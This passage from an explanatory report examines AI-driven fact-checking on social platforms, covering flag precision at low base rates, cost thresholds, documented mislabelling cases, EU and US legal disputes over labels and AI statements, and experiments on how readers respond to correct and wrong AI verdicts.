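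Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. Two of the three models were from an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made mistakes. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show what the website would have answered on the first day. X didn't respond.

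Chatbots seem to do better on established subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. The common faults were giving outdated figures and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots were also better than search engines at not spreading falsehoods in the test of foreign propaganda that Huo reported, which the American broadcaster NPR designed with NewsGuard.

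## How many true posts get flagged, and what that costs

Most tests of AI fact-checkers use claims chosen because they looked doubtful. A platform that checked every post would mostly be checking true ones, so even a low rate of wrong flags would mean many true posts were flagged. Even if a system were right about 95% of all posts, most of the posts it flagged could be true.

### Why most flags can be wrong

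Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 2% are false. Its software catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These inputs are only illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| True posts | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All posts | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software judges 94.9% of the posts correctly, but only 18,000 of its 67,000 flags are on false posts, a precision of about 27%. If a reader knows nothing about a post except that it was flagged, the post is probably true.

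The cause is the low prevalence, meaning the share of all checked posts that are false. The relationship is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flagged post is false = (share false ÷ share true) × (share of false posts flagged ÷ share of true posts flagged)

The odds that a flagged post is false are therefore (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 0.37, or a 27% chance. The flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by 18, but the odds started at 1 to 49.

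If the software wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true posts, it would flag 4,900 of them, and precision would rise to about 79%. Catching more false posts would help far less. Even if the software caught all of them, precision would reach only 29% if it still wrongly flagged 5% of true posts. A platform that wants readers to trust its flags should therefore reduce false positives first.

The platform could also check only posts that users have already reported. If half of these are false, the original software would reach a precision of about 95%. Half is a plausible guess, since Grok rated as true about half of the posts that X users questioned, and X already uses requests and questions like these to choose posts for its AI note writers. But the software may wrongly flag more than 5% of the true posts in this group, because true posts that attract reports usually look suspicious, and whatever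 fooled the users may fool the software too. If it flagged 20% of them, precision would be 82%. The platform would also miss every false post that nobody reported.

### How many posts are false

The best recent estimates come from Europe. Science Feedback (2025), a French fact-checking organisation, sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, giving more weight to widely seen posts, and professional fact-checkers assessed them. The table uses figures from the second round (Science Feedback, 2026), except for LinkedIn, whose figure comes from the first. The last two columns are calculated as before, assuming the software catches 90% of false posts.

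| Platform | Estimated prevalence | Precision if 5% of true posts get a flag | Precision if 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 86% | 98% |
| Facebook | 15% | 76% | 97% |
| YouTube | 12% | 71% | 96% |
| X | 11% | 69% | 96% |
| Instagram | 8% | 61% | 94% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 27% | 79% |

Most of these estimates are far above 2%, but they cover only posts on topics of public interest, weighted by how many people saw them, according to Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*. If such posts made up a tenth of what people see on X, and the rest contained nothing false, a prevalence of 11% would fall to 1.1%. A platform could check only posts on those topics, but it would first need software that recognises them reliably.

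The definition of a false post matters even more. Allen, Watts and Rand's vaccine study counted only links that fact-checkers had flagged. Under that definition, the share of views going to false posts falls to about 0.3%, and only about one in 20 of the original software's flags would be right.

Sampling adds uncertainty too. With 2,000 posts per platform, it alone would put X's figure anywhere from roughly 9.6% to 12.4%. Amarasinghe, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026), who analysed data from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, point out that researchers rarely quantify the several sources of error in such estimates together. In the first round, only LinkedIn supplied the random sample that Science Feedback had requested. Science Feedback is also a professional fact-checker, so it isn't neutral on how much there is to check.

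### When a platform should flag a post

Precision measures how often flags are wrong, but a platform also has to decide how often is too often. That depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a post is false, *A* the cost of flagging a true post and *B* the cost of missing a false one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. The platform should flag the post when flagging costs less:

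(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *B*

Adding *p* × *A* to both sides gives *A* < *p* × (*A* + *B*), so the rule is:

flag if *p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If flagging a true post is as bad as missing a false one, the threshold for flagging is a 50% chance that the post is false. If a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. For a post that recommends a poisonous cure, a miss might be four times as bad as a wrong flag, and then a 20% chance would be enough.

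In the nine-to-one case, a missed false post counts as one unit of harm and a wrongly flagged true post as nine. On the million posts, the original software causes 49,000 × 9 + 2,000 = 443,000 units, while flagging nothing would cause only 20,000. The improved software, with a precision of 79%, still causes 46,100, so the platform would do better to switch it off. It would cause less harm than flagging nothing only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 490 true posts. On 10,000 reported posts, half of them false, the original software is worth running because it causes 2,750 units of harm, compared with 5,000 for flagging nothing.

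These totals assume that the platform shows every flag. Better software would estimate the probability that each post is false, and the platform could then show only the flags above 90%. That works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten posts scored at 90% are false. But a model calibrated on a test set that is half false will be badly overconfident on a platform where 2% of posts are false. If it gives a post there a 95% chance of being false, the same evidence justifies only about 28%.

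A needless link to an encyclopedia does less damage than a needless "false", but a link that hardly anyone opens also prevents very little harm, so *B*, the harm that the flag would have prevented, is smaller too. A reader aid therefore needs a lower threshold than a verdict only if the damage from a needless flag shrinks by a larger proportion than *B* does. If a needless link does a third as much harm as a missing one, the threshold is 25%.

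No accuracy test can measure how much harm a wrong flag or a missed falsehood does. Much of the harm from a wrong flag falls on the post's author, who loses readers and reputation, but readers may also come to doubt something true. A false post that goes unflagged harms the public. The company that sets the threshold for flagging may suffer little from either mistake.

### Wrong flags on record

On 15 April 2019, YouTube displayed a box about the attacks of 11 September 2001 below live news coverage of the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. YouTube had introduced these boxes the year before to counter conspiracy theories, and Fortune (2019) reports that this one contained a snippet from Encyclopedia Britannica. BuzzFeed News found it on at least three livestreams from major outlets, where it disappeared after several minutes. A YouTube spokesperson confirmed that an algorithm had triggered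 the boxes and said that "our systems sometimes make the wrong call". Fortune reported that the software had mistaken the smoke for footage from 2001, but BuzzFeed News considered the cause unclear.

The panel was a reader aid, and its text from Britannica was presumably accurate, but its placement could still have misled viewers. Axios' *YouTube's bogus Notre Dame-9/11 connection* (2019) observed that they could have come away thinking the news outlets themselves saw a link between the fire and the attacks.

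Twitter made a similar mistake on 26 June 2020, when it was labelling posts that spread the theory that 5G phone masts cause COVID-19. The Week's *Twitter is now flagging the use of 'oxygen' and 'frequency'* describes users discovering that any post containing both words got a "get the facts" label, which linked to a page titled "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus". Users made a game of triggering the label. One post quoted by Gizmodo (2020) was about a scuba diver whose frequent breathing used up too much oxygen. Accounts differ on exactly which words triggered the label, but Twitter told Business Insider that it had made a mistake and blamed its algorithm. Wasim Ahmed, a social media researcher, warned that the mistaken labels could draw more attention to the conspiracy theory.

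A current LLM would be very unlikely to confuse scuba diving with 5G, so this case is weak evidence of how often AI wrongly flags posts today. It is better evidence of the effect of a wrong flag, because people who had never heard of the 5G theory came across it under jokes about breathing.

People can make disputed calls too. Lead Stories, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, had a long dispute with the BMJ, a medical journal, over one of its fact-checks. On 2 November 2021 the BMJ published an investigation into poor research practices at Ventavia, a contractor on Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial. Lead Stories published a fact-check of it on 10 November, and Facebook users who tried to share the article saw a "missing context" warning. The BMJ called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" in *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors*.

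Lead Stories (2021) replied that the BMJ had failed to document any inaccuracy. Lead Stories had put the whistleblower's allegations to Pfizer, Ventavia and the American drug regulator, and published their answers. It also checked Ventavia's claim that she hadn't worked on the Pfizer trial, and published a letter welcoming her to the trial team. This was useful reporting, but adding it to a story is different from warning people about the story. According to the New Statesman, Lead Stories editor Alan Duke told the BMJ that Facebook had created the label for content that "could mislead without additional context but which was otherwise true or real". He noted that anti-vaccine activists were sharing the article, although it didn't suggest the trial's overall findings were skewed.

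Whether this was a false positive depends on what the label meant. If it meant "true, but read this too", Lead Stories has a reasonable defence. If readers took it as a warning that the BMJ was unreliable, the label was wrong. Duke conceded that Facebook's messages could sound "overly aggressive and scary", but said Lead Stories couldn't change them. Lead Stories was responsible for the rating and Facebook for its wording, so the BMJ had to argue with both. In January 2022 the BMJ accused them of censorship, and Lead Stories (2022) responded with a second defence of its fact-check.

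AI can also make the opposite error and confirm a false post. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) counted 353 requests for Grok to check the video and 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though a few replies still treated the footage as real. That version of Grok is now old, but Full Fact recorded similar mistakes in 2026.

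Vouching for a false post is probably worse than overlooking it, so a system that can also answer "true" needs a second threshold. Suppose vouching for a false post is nine times as bad as staying silent about a true one. By the same reasoning, the system should say "true" only when the probability of falsehood is below 10%. If it says "false" only above 90%, it should give no verdict between 10% and 90%. In the first hours of a war, most videos would probably fall in that range.

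### Appeals and the duty to give reasons

An author who thinks a flag is wrong can usually start by appealing to the platform, but this can be slow. The BMJ's staff spent two months in what they called an "opaque" process without success, according to SciTechDaily. Posts spread mostly in their first days, so if an author wins an appeal after two months, few people will read the post after that.

European law gives authors firmer rights. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires hosting services to give users clear and specific reasons whenever they remove content or restrict access to it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse a measure without undue delay if a complaint shows that it was unjustified. The platform must also explain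 its decision and tell the user about independent dispute settlement. It must have qualified staff supervise these decisions and may not leave them solely to automated systems.

Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording of the supervision requirement could be read to let staff oversee the process without examining each complaint. On that reading, an AI could reject an appeal against another AI's flag, as long as a qualified person was watching the system as a whole.

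It is also unclear how far these rights extend to flags. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database. The European Commission's technical guide to that database, *API and Schema*, lists "Labelled content" as a type of visibility restriction, next to removal and demotion, and includes a keyword for misinformation and a field for automated decisions. So the Commission evidently expects platforms to give reasons for some labels. But the duty to give reasons applies when a platform acts because content is illegal or breaks its terms, and a false post may do neither. A note that adds context to a permitted post could therefore fall outside Article 17, even if most readers take it to mean "false".

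When platforms do give reasons, the reasons may be too vague to answer. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil liberties group, complained that Facebook often left users unable to tell which rule they had broken or why. An AI could easily write a more specific explanation for every flag, and the platform could store the evidence the AI used. Ó Fathaigh (2025) examines how the DSA can protect freedom of expression when platforms remove content they class as disinformation, and that protection is much more useful to an author who knows what to contest.

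### Suing over a label

In the United States, people whose posts were labeled by fact-checkers have sued for defamation, with little success. The main case is that of John Stossel, a journalist with over a million Facebook followers. In September 2020 he posted a video arguing that bad policies, more than climate change, had caused that year's forest fires in California. Facebook added a "missing context" label and showed the video to fewer people. The label linked to an article on Climate Feedback, a website run by Science Feedback. The article rated as misleading the claim that poor management, not climate change, causes forest fires.

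Stossel objected that he had never made that claim, and his video does say that climate change "has made things worse". The article was a response to several Facebook posts, so one verdict covered claims that differed slightly. Software that matches posts to old fact-checks could repeat that mistake on a far larger scale. Stossel also challenged a "partly false" label on a second video. He alleged that the first video, which had drawn almost 1.2 million views, got hardly any more after it was labeled, and that his monthly advertising income later fell by nearly half.

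In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case and did not let Stossel try again. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and the judge held that the labels expressed opinions about the videos. Calling the process a "fact-check" didn't make them statements of objective fact. The linked articles also disclosed the reviewers' grounds, and Stossel had identified nothing false in them. In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, Goldman (2022) sees the case as another example of how linking to sources can turn a statement into protected opinion.

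This is awkward for anyone who wants platforms to state what is true, because readers presumably heed a fact-check because they think it is more than an opinion. Under the ruling, platforms do at least benefit from showing their evidence. An AI verdict with sound sources might well get the same protection, but one that cites nothing or invents its sources would have a much weaker claim to it.

### When the AI makes the statement

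The *Stossel* ruling left open whether Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post, also protects the platforms' own labels. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the law doesn't protect content that a company's own AI generates. Few courts have had to decide such cases. Haynes Boone, a law firm, lists a suit against Microsoft that went to arbitration, one against Meta that settled, and a claim by a solar company, Wolf River Electric, over an AI statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company.

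After settling with Meta, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google. He alleges that its AI falsely connected him with sexual assaults, a shooting and the Capitol riot of January 2021, and Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The court didn't decide whether Google defamed him, because at this stage Delaware courts consider only whether a claim could possibly succeed. The judge even accepted, for now, his allegation that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him, a figure that came from Google's AI.

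The difficult part for Starbuck will be proving "actual malice". An American public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. No Google employee wrote the statements in his complaint, so he relies partly on two written warnings that the company's legal department received before the AI produced those statements. For the same reason, an author who finds a false AI verdict would be wise to send the company a dated complaint.

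Google cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 case in Georgia that OpenAI won. But the Delaware judge noted that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence about what the reader knew and which disclaimers had appeared. Disclaimers are a poor defence for a platform that wants people to rely on its flags, because a warning not to trust a "false" label would make the label nearly useless.

German courts have been much more willing to hold companies responsible. In August 2025 Grok told a user on X that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its money from federal funds. LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, barred xAI, the company behind Grok, from repeating the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did. Campact denied receiving state money and xAI offered no evidence, so the court treated the claim as untrue. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own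 by presenting them on Grok's account. Users would give Grok's answers extra weight because Grok described them as fact-based.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, went further in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps, apparently by mixing them up with other firms. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so Google couldn't use the DSA's protection for companies that host other people's content. Google argued that readers could check the links. The court replied that a company can be liable for a self-contained statement even if further research would disprove it, just as a newspaper can be liable for what a headline conveys to people who read only the front page. The ruling is not yet final, and Connor reports that Google has said it will appeal.

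Links therefore helped Meta in California but not Google in Munich. The legal systems differ, but Climate Feedback's article also explained the grounds for its rating, while none of the pages Google linked to connected the publishers with the other firms. The German rulings also concern false statements about named organisations. A county clerk whose accurate post about vote totals got a "false" label might find it harder to sue, because the label would be about the post and only indirectly about the clerk.

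## What verdict labels do to belief and sharing

A "false" label helps only if people who see it believe the post less or share it less. Researchers have tested this mostly with professional fact-checkers' verdicts on stories that really were false, so the results show roughly what a platform could expect from an AI that made no mistakes.

### Correct labels from fact-checkers

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels generally make supporters of both main American parties less likely to believe or spread false posts. How much the labels help depends on their design and the content of the post.

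In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 of their own experiments, which included 14,133 Americans. Each participant saw between 12 and 36 news posts, some true and some false. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no labels or warning labels on most of the false posts. In ten experiments, participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and in the other 11 they said whether they would share them. The labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

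These are relative reductions. If 40 of every 100 people would have believed a false headline, about 29 would still believe it with a 27.6% reduction.

Martel and Rand also measured trust in fact-checkers, because many of the people who see the most misinformation are conservatives who distrust them. Among the most distrustful participants, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Distrust removed more than half of the effect on belief but didn't make the labels backfire. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found no evidence that trust changed the effect on sharing.

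People who say they distrust fact-checkers still heed their labels, which is odd. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) gives several possible reasons. People may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check, or a label may prompt them to look harder at the headline. They may also worry that sharing something with a warning on it will hurt their reputation. The last explanation fits the figures for the distrustful group quite well, since their sharing fell by more than their belief did.

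A survey about headlines can't show how labels work in a feed. Participants had agreed to consider every headline, whereas most people scrolling through a feed will miss some labels. They answered straight after seeing the label, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts, and saying "I would share this" had no consequences. Averages may also be misleading about the minority of people who see a lot of misinformation. As Martel told MIT Sloan, most people don't see much, so a platform needs to know how labels affect those who do. The labels also went only on false posts, so these experiments don't test what happens when a true post is labelled false.

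Some experiments found weaker effects. Zhang, a researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two kinds of Twitter label on a false post about immigration, and neither directly reduced the post's credibility or people's intention to share it. Martel and Rand cite a paper by Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), which concluded that Twitter's "disputed" tags may not reduce belief in fake news, and that they reduce willingness to share it only among Democrats and independents.

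The wording may explain part of the difference. Readers who see "Disputed" learn that somebody objects, but not who is right. In *Real solutions for fake news?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a "Rated false" tag lowered belief more than "Disputed" did. This is one reason to use explicit verdicts, at least once there is enough evidence for one.

### What happens to a post after a note appears

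Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied posts on X from March to June 2023 in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They estimated that after a Community Note appeared, posts received 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than they would have without one. Views fell by less, so many people still saw the posts but fewer passed them on.

Other researchers have found effects of similar size. Chuai and colleagues, who used a different method, estimated that reposts fell by between 45.6% and 55.2% for the same months. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026) followed 237,180 posts for 36 hours each and estimated that shares fell by 61.2% once a note appeared.

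These effects are about twice as large as those in the surveys, and they are effects on actual reposts. But a note, unlike a bare label, comes with an explanation and the approval of its raters. A fall in reposts also doesn't prove that readers stopped believing the post, since some may still believe it but not want to be seen sharing it. Notes also affect authors. The University of Rochester describes research in which authors deleted posts after a note became public, and verified users were particularly quick to do so.

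The overall benefit of notes depends on whether a false post gets one and how early. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 750 of them come before the note appears. If the note then cuts the remaining 250 by 46%, it prevents 115 reposts, or 11.5% of the total.

This is probably why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It found no evidence that introducing Community Notes significantly reduced engagement with misleading tweets, and suggested that notes come too late to affect posts when they are spreading fastest. Both results can be right, because notes may work well on the posts that get them in time even if the system does little about misleading posts as a whole.

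Faster verdicts could prevent many more reposts. If a verdict appeared after the first 50 reposts and had the same effect, it would prevent about 440 of the 1,000. Grok already answers in about a minute, but readers may not respond to an unreviewed AI verdict as they do to a note that people from both sides have approved.

### What labels do to posts without one

When some false posts carry a warning, readers may conclude that posts without one have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) show in *The Implied Truth Effect* that this inference can be rational.

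Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines, half of them true, and thinks that fact-checkers have examined half of all headlines and put a warning on every false one they found. The reader expects warnings on 25 of the 50 false headlines. Of the 75 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so the reader should give an unlabelled headline a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. If the reader thinks fact-checkers examine only 5% of headlines, that chance rises from 50% to just 51%.

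Pennycook and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 on 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those six, especially when the headline suited the reader's politics. But the group that saw warnings also rated the headlines without them as more accurate than the other group did.

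A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a blunter "FALSE" label and asked about sharing. MIT News reports that without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false stories. When some false stories were labelled, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the unlabelled ones.

At those rates, labelling reduces the total sharing of false stories only if it covers more than about 32% of them. Actual coverage can be much lower. NewsGuard found no Community Note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined. The 32% threshold is rough, though, because readers who rarely see labels have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

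The evidence for the effect is also mixed. Clayton and colleagues found that neither "Disputed" nor "Rated false" tags changed belief in untagged headlines. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* describes the wider research on labeling individual items as extensive but conflicting.

When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true stories "TRUE", the absence of a label no longer suggested that a story had passed a check. The effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. With both labels in use, people would consider sharing only 13.7% of the stories marked "FALSE".

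An AI could label far more posts "true" than professional fact-checkers do. It could also worsen the problem of readers trusting false posts that have no label. If people believe that software checks every post, they have good reason to trust an unlabelled one, but that trust will be misplaced whenever the software checks fewer posts, or misses more false ones, than they think.

Constant warnings may also make people doubt everything. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) used survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. These reduced belief in false information but also made people more sceptical of true information.

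Even a small effect of this kind could matter, because most posts are true. Suppose someone reads 1,000 posts, of which 20 are false. If belief in the false posts fell by ten percentage points, they would believe two fewer false posts, but if belief in the true posts fell by just one point, they would also believe nearly ten fewer true ones.

It is less clear that labels on specific posts do this kind of damage. Two of the three measures Hoes and colleagues tested concern misinformation in general, so they don't help people decide which items to doubt. Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in true headlines, while tags on particular headlines didn't. A platform that wants to avoid spreading doubt would do better to judge individual claims than to issue general warnings about misinformation.

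### When ChatGPT gave the verdicts

DeVerna and colleagues tested verdicts from an AI that was often unsure and sometimes wrong. All 2,159 American participants saw the same 40 political headlines. Half were true and half false, and half favoured one party and half the other. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

Within each of these sets, a control group saw only the headlines. A second group always saw ChatGPT's answer below the headline, and a third could reveal it by clicking a button. The researchers ran these groups in March 2023. A year later, at the request of the paper's reviewers, they added a fourth group, which saw fact-checks written by a person.

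The researchers told the AI, ChatGPT 3.5, that they had seen a claim that day and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) false and was unsure about the other two. But it called only three of the 20 true headlines true. It was unsure about 13 (65%) and called four (20%) false.

The table compares people who always saw the AI's answers with people who saw none. The changes are in percentage points, and "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

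| Headline and AI verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | No clear change | +11.1 |
| True, AI unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | No clear change |
| False, AI unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False, called false | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |

On average, discernment, the gap between belief in true and in false headlines, did not improve. It shrank by 4.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range was from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so any benefit was probably small. Discernment in sharing hardly changed.

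Most of the estimated loss in belief discernment comes from six headlines. ChatGPT labeled four true headlines false. These were a fifth of all the true headlines, so a 12.8-point fall in belief in them lowers average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It labeled two false headlines uncertain. These were a tenth of the false headlines, so a 9.1-point rise in belief in them raises average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together, these changes account for roughly 3.5 points of the 4.5-point loss in discernment.

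The 18 correct "false" verdicts could have made up for this, but they had no clear effect on belief. That is hard to reconcile with Martel and Rand's results. Distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation, because human fact-checks hardly changed belief in the false headlines either. Perhaps belief in these headlines was already too low to fall much further, or a paragraph from a chatbot is easier to ignore than a short label.

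The human fact-checks did raise discernment, by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing. Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines, which people became 15.6 points more likely to believe. This is the reverse of the general scepticism that Hoes and colleagues found, and further evidence that "true" verdicts are worth giving. But the comparison with AI isn't fair, because the human checks opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, commented on the publisher's reputation and were right every time. Their readers also took part a year later than everyone else. The result is better evidence that clear, accurate verdicts help than that people write better fact-checks than AI.

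Letting people choose whether to see the AI's answers didn't help. The group with the button looked at the answers for slightly more than half of the headlines, and its discernment was almost the same as the control group's. When the AI had correctly called a false headline false, people who chose to look at its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who hadn't looked. The answers may not have caused this. People may have opened them mainly for headlines they already found believable, perhaps hoping for confirmation, and then ignored a reply they didn't like.

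ChatGPT 3.5 is now obsolete, and DeVerna already called it outdated when Dolan interviewed him for *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (2025). The model had to answer from memory, and the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, which may be why it was unsure about so many of the true ones. Its error rates are more out of date than the estimates of how people react to its errors, but those estimates are based on only four mislabelled headlines and two uncertain ones.

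Later experiments have been more encouraging. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI had been involved, even among readers who didn't already like AI. The experiments varied the stated source of the fact-check but not the quality of the model. A study described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) found that AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that answers from Grok and Perplexity, both much newer than ChatGPT 3.5, shifted people's beliefs. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) notes that the evidence on whose labels work best is mixed, but these results suggest that the poor results of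 the 2023 experiment came more from ChatGPT 3.5's errors and hesitation than from any general resistance to AI.

A rough calculation shows how much these errors could matter on a platform. Suppose software checks the same million posts, of which 2% are false, and correctly flags 18,000 false posts but wrongly flags 49,000 true ones. Suppose also that one person reads each post, and that readers would have believed 40% of the false ones. If correct flags reduce belief as much as Martel and Rand's labels did, they prevent about 2,000 false beliefs. If wrong flags reduce belief as much as ChatGPT's did, they prevent about 6,200 true beliefs. With software that wrongly flags only 0.5% of true posts, that loss falls to about 600, and the flags do more good than harm. These estimates rely on two quite different experiments and count every belief equally, so only the general pattern deserves much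 weight.

### Telling readers how accurate the checker is

In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a platform could persuade doubtful readers by publishing how accurate its fact-checking software is. All 1,372 participants in the two-part study read an invented claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought Kentucky's violent crime rate to its lowest in 50 years. They then read a correction, supposedly from an automated fact-checker, stating that gun ownership hadn't changed.

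In the first part, about 300 people guessed beforehand how accurate such a checker would be. Their guesses averaged 70% but ranged from 0% to 100%. After the correction, people who supported gun control remained more inclined to believe the claim, which suited their views.

In the second part, Amaddio and colleagues told some of about 1,070 people that the checker was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate, but gave both groups the same correction. People who read the higher figure believed the false claim about half a point less on a scale from −3 to +3.

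The higher figure also weakened the influence of prior views, measured on a seven-point scale that combined support for gun control with liberal politics. Each additional point on that scale went with 0.43 points more belief in the claim when the checker was described as 67% accurate, and 0.28 points more when it was described as 97% accurate. Two people three points apart on the scale would therefore differ in belief by about 1.3 points at 67% stated accuracy, and still by about 0.8 points at 97%.

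Here liberals resisted the correction and rated the checker less reliable than conservatives did. Conservatives are usually more suspicious of fact-checkers, and in the first part they had expected this one to be less accurate than liberals had. People's opinion of a checker may therefore depend a good deal on whether it has just contradicted them.

The study tested a single claim on a heated subject. Every participant received a correction, so the study can't show how much the correction itself helped. In the same laboratory's earlier work without any correction, the correlation between people's views on gun control and belief in the claim was 0.44. In this study it was 0.34 with the 67% checker and 0.23 with the 97% one, which suggests that both corrections helped. Some participants may have doubted the 97% figure, since participants rated that checker only slightly more reliable than the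 other (5.0 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale).

A platform could truthfully call the software in the calculation above "95% accurate", and readers would probably give its flags more weight, even though its precision is only 27%. A platform that wants people to heed its labels therefore has a reason to publish its accuracy and leave out its precision.

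## Whether readers follow AI when it is wrong

People who follow a fact-checker that is right 95% of the time benefit from most of its answers but are misled by the rest. How much this harms them depends on over-reliance, which is how often they accept wrong answers. In DeVerna and colleagues' headline experiment, ChatGPT's wrong verdicts made people doubt true headlines, but only four true headlines received wrong verdicts. A better test would include more wrong answers and a comparison group that judges the same claims without seeing those answers.

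Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, with 80 people who each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

Each person belonged to one of five groups of 16. People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly, little better than chance. Those who also saw ten passages retrieved by software from Wikipedia got 73% right. Another group saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model had received the same passages and had to state whether each claim was true. This group got 74% right and took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those who read the passages.

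On average, people judged claims as accurately with the explanation as with the passages, and much faster. But GPT-3.5 judged only 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how often people were correct when GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right answer and when it didn't.

| What people saw | Did it include the AI's verdict? | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
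| Claim only | No | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | No | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | Yes | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for both sides | No | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and AI explanation | Yes | 87% | 43% |

The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were harder for everyone, but people who read its wrong explanations did worse than people who had no help. Many said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject, or that they found its quotations from Wikipedia convincing. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

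Readers also rejected some correct answers. One person believed a false claim about a music room for prisoners at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour. For every 100 claims, readers of the explanations rejected about ten correct answers and about eight wrong ones. They would have scored slightly higher, 78%, by accepting every answer.

### How accurate the AI has to be

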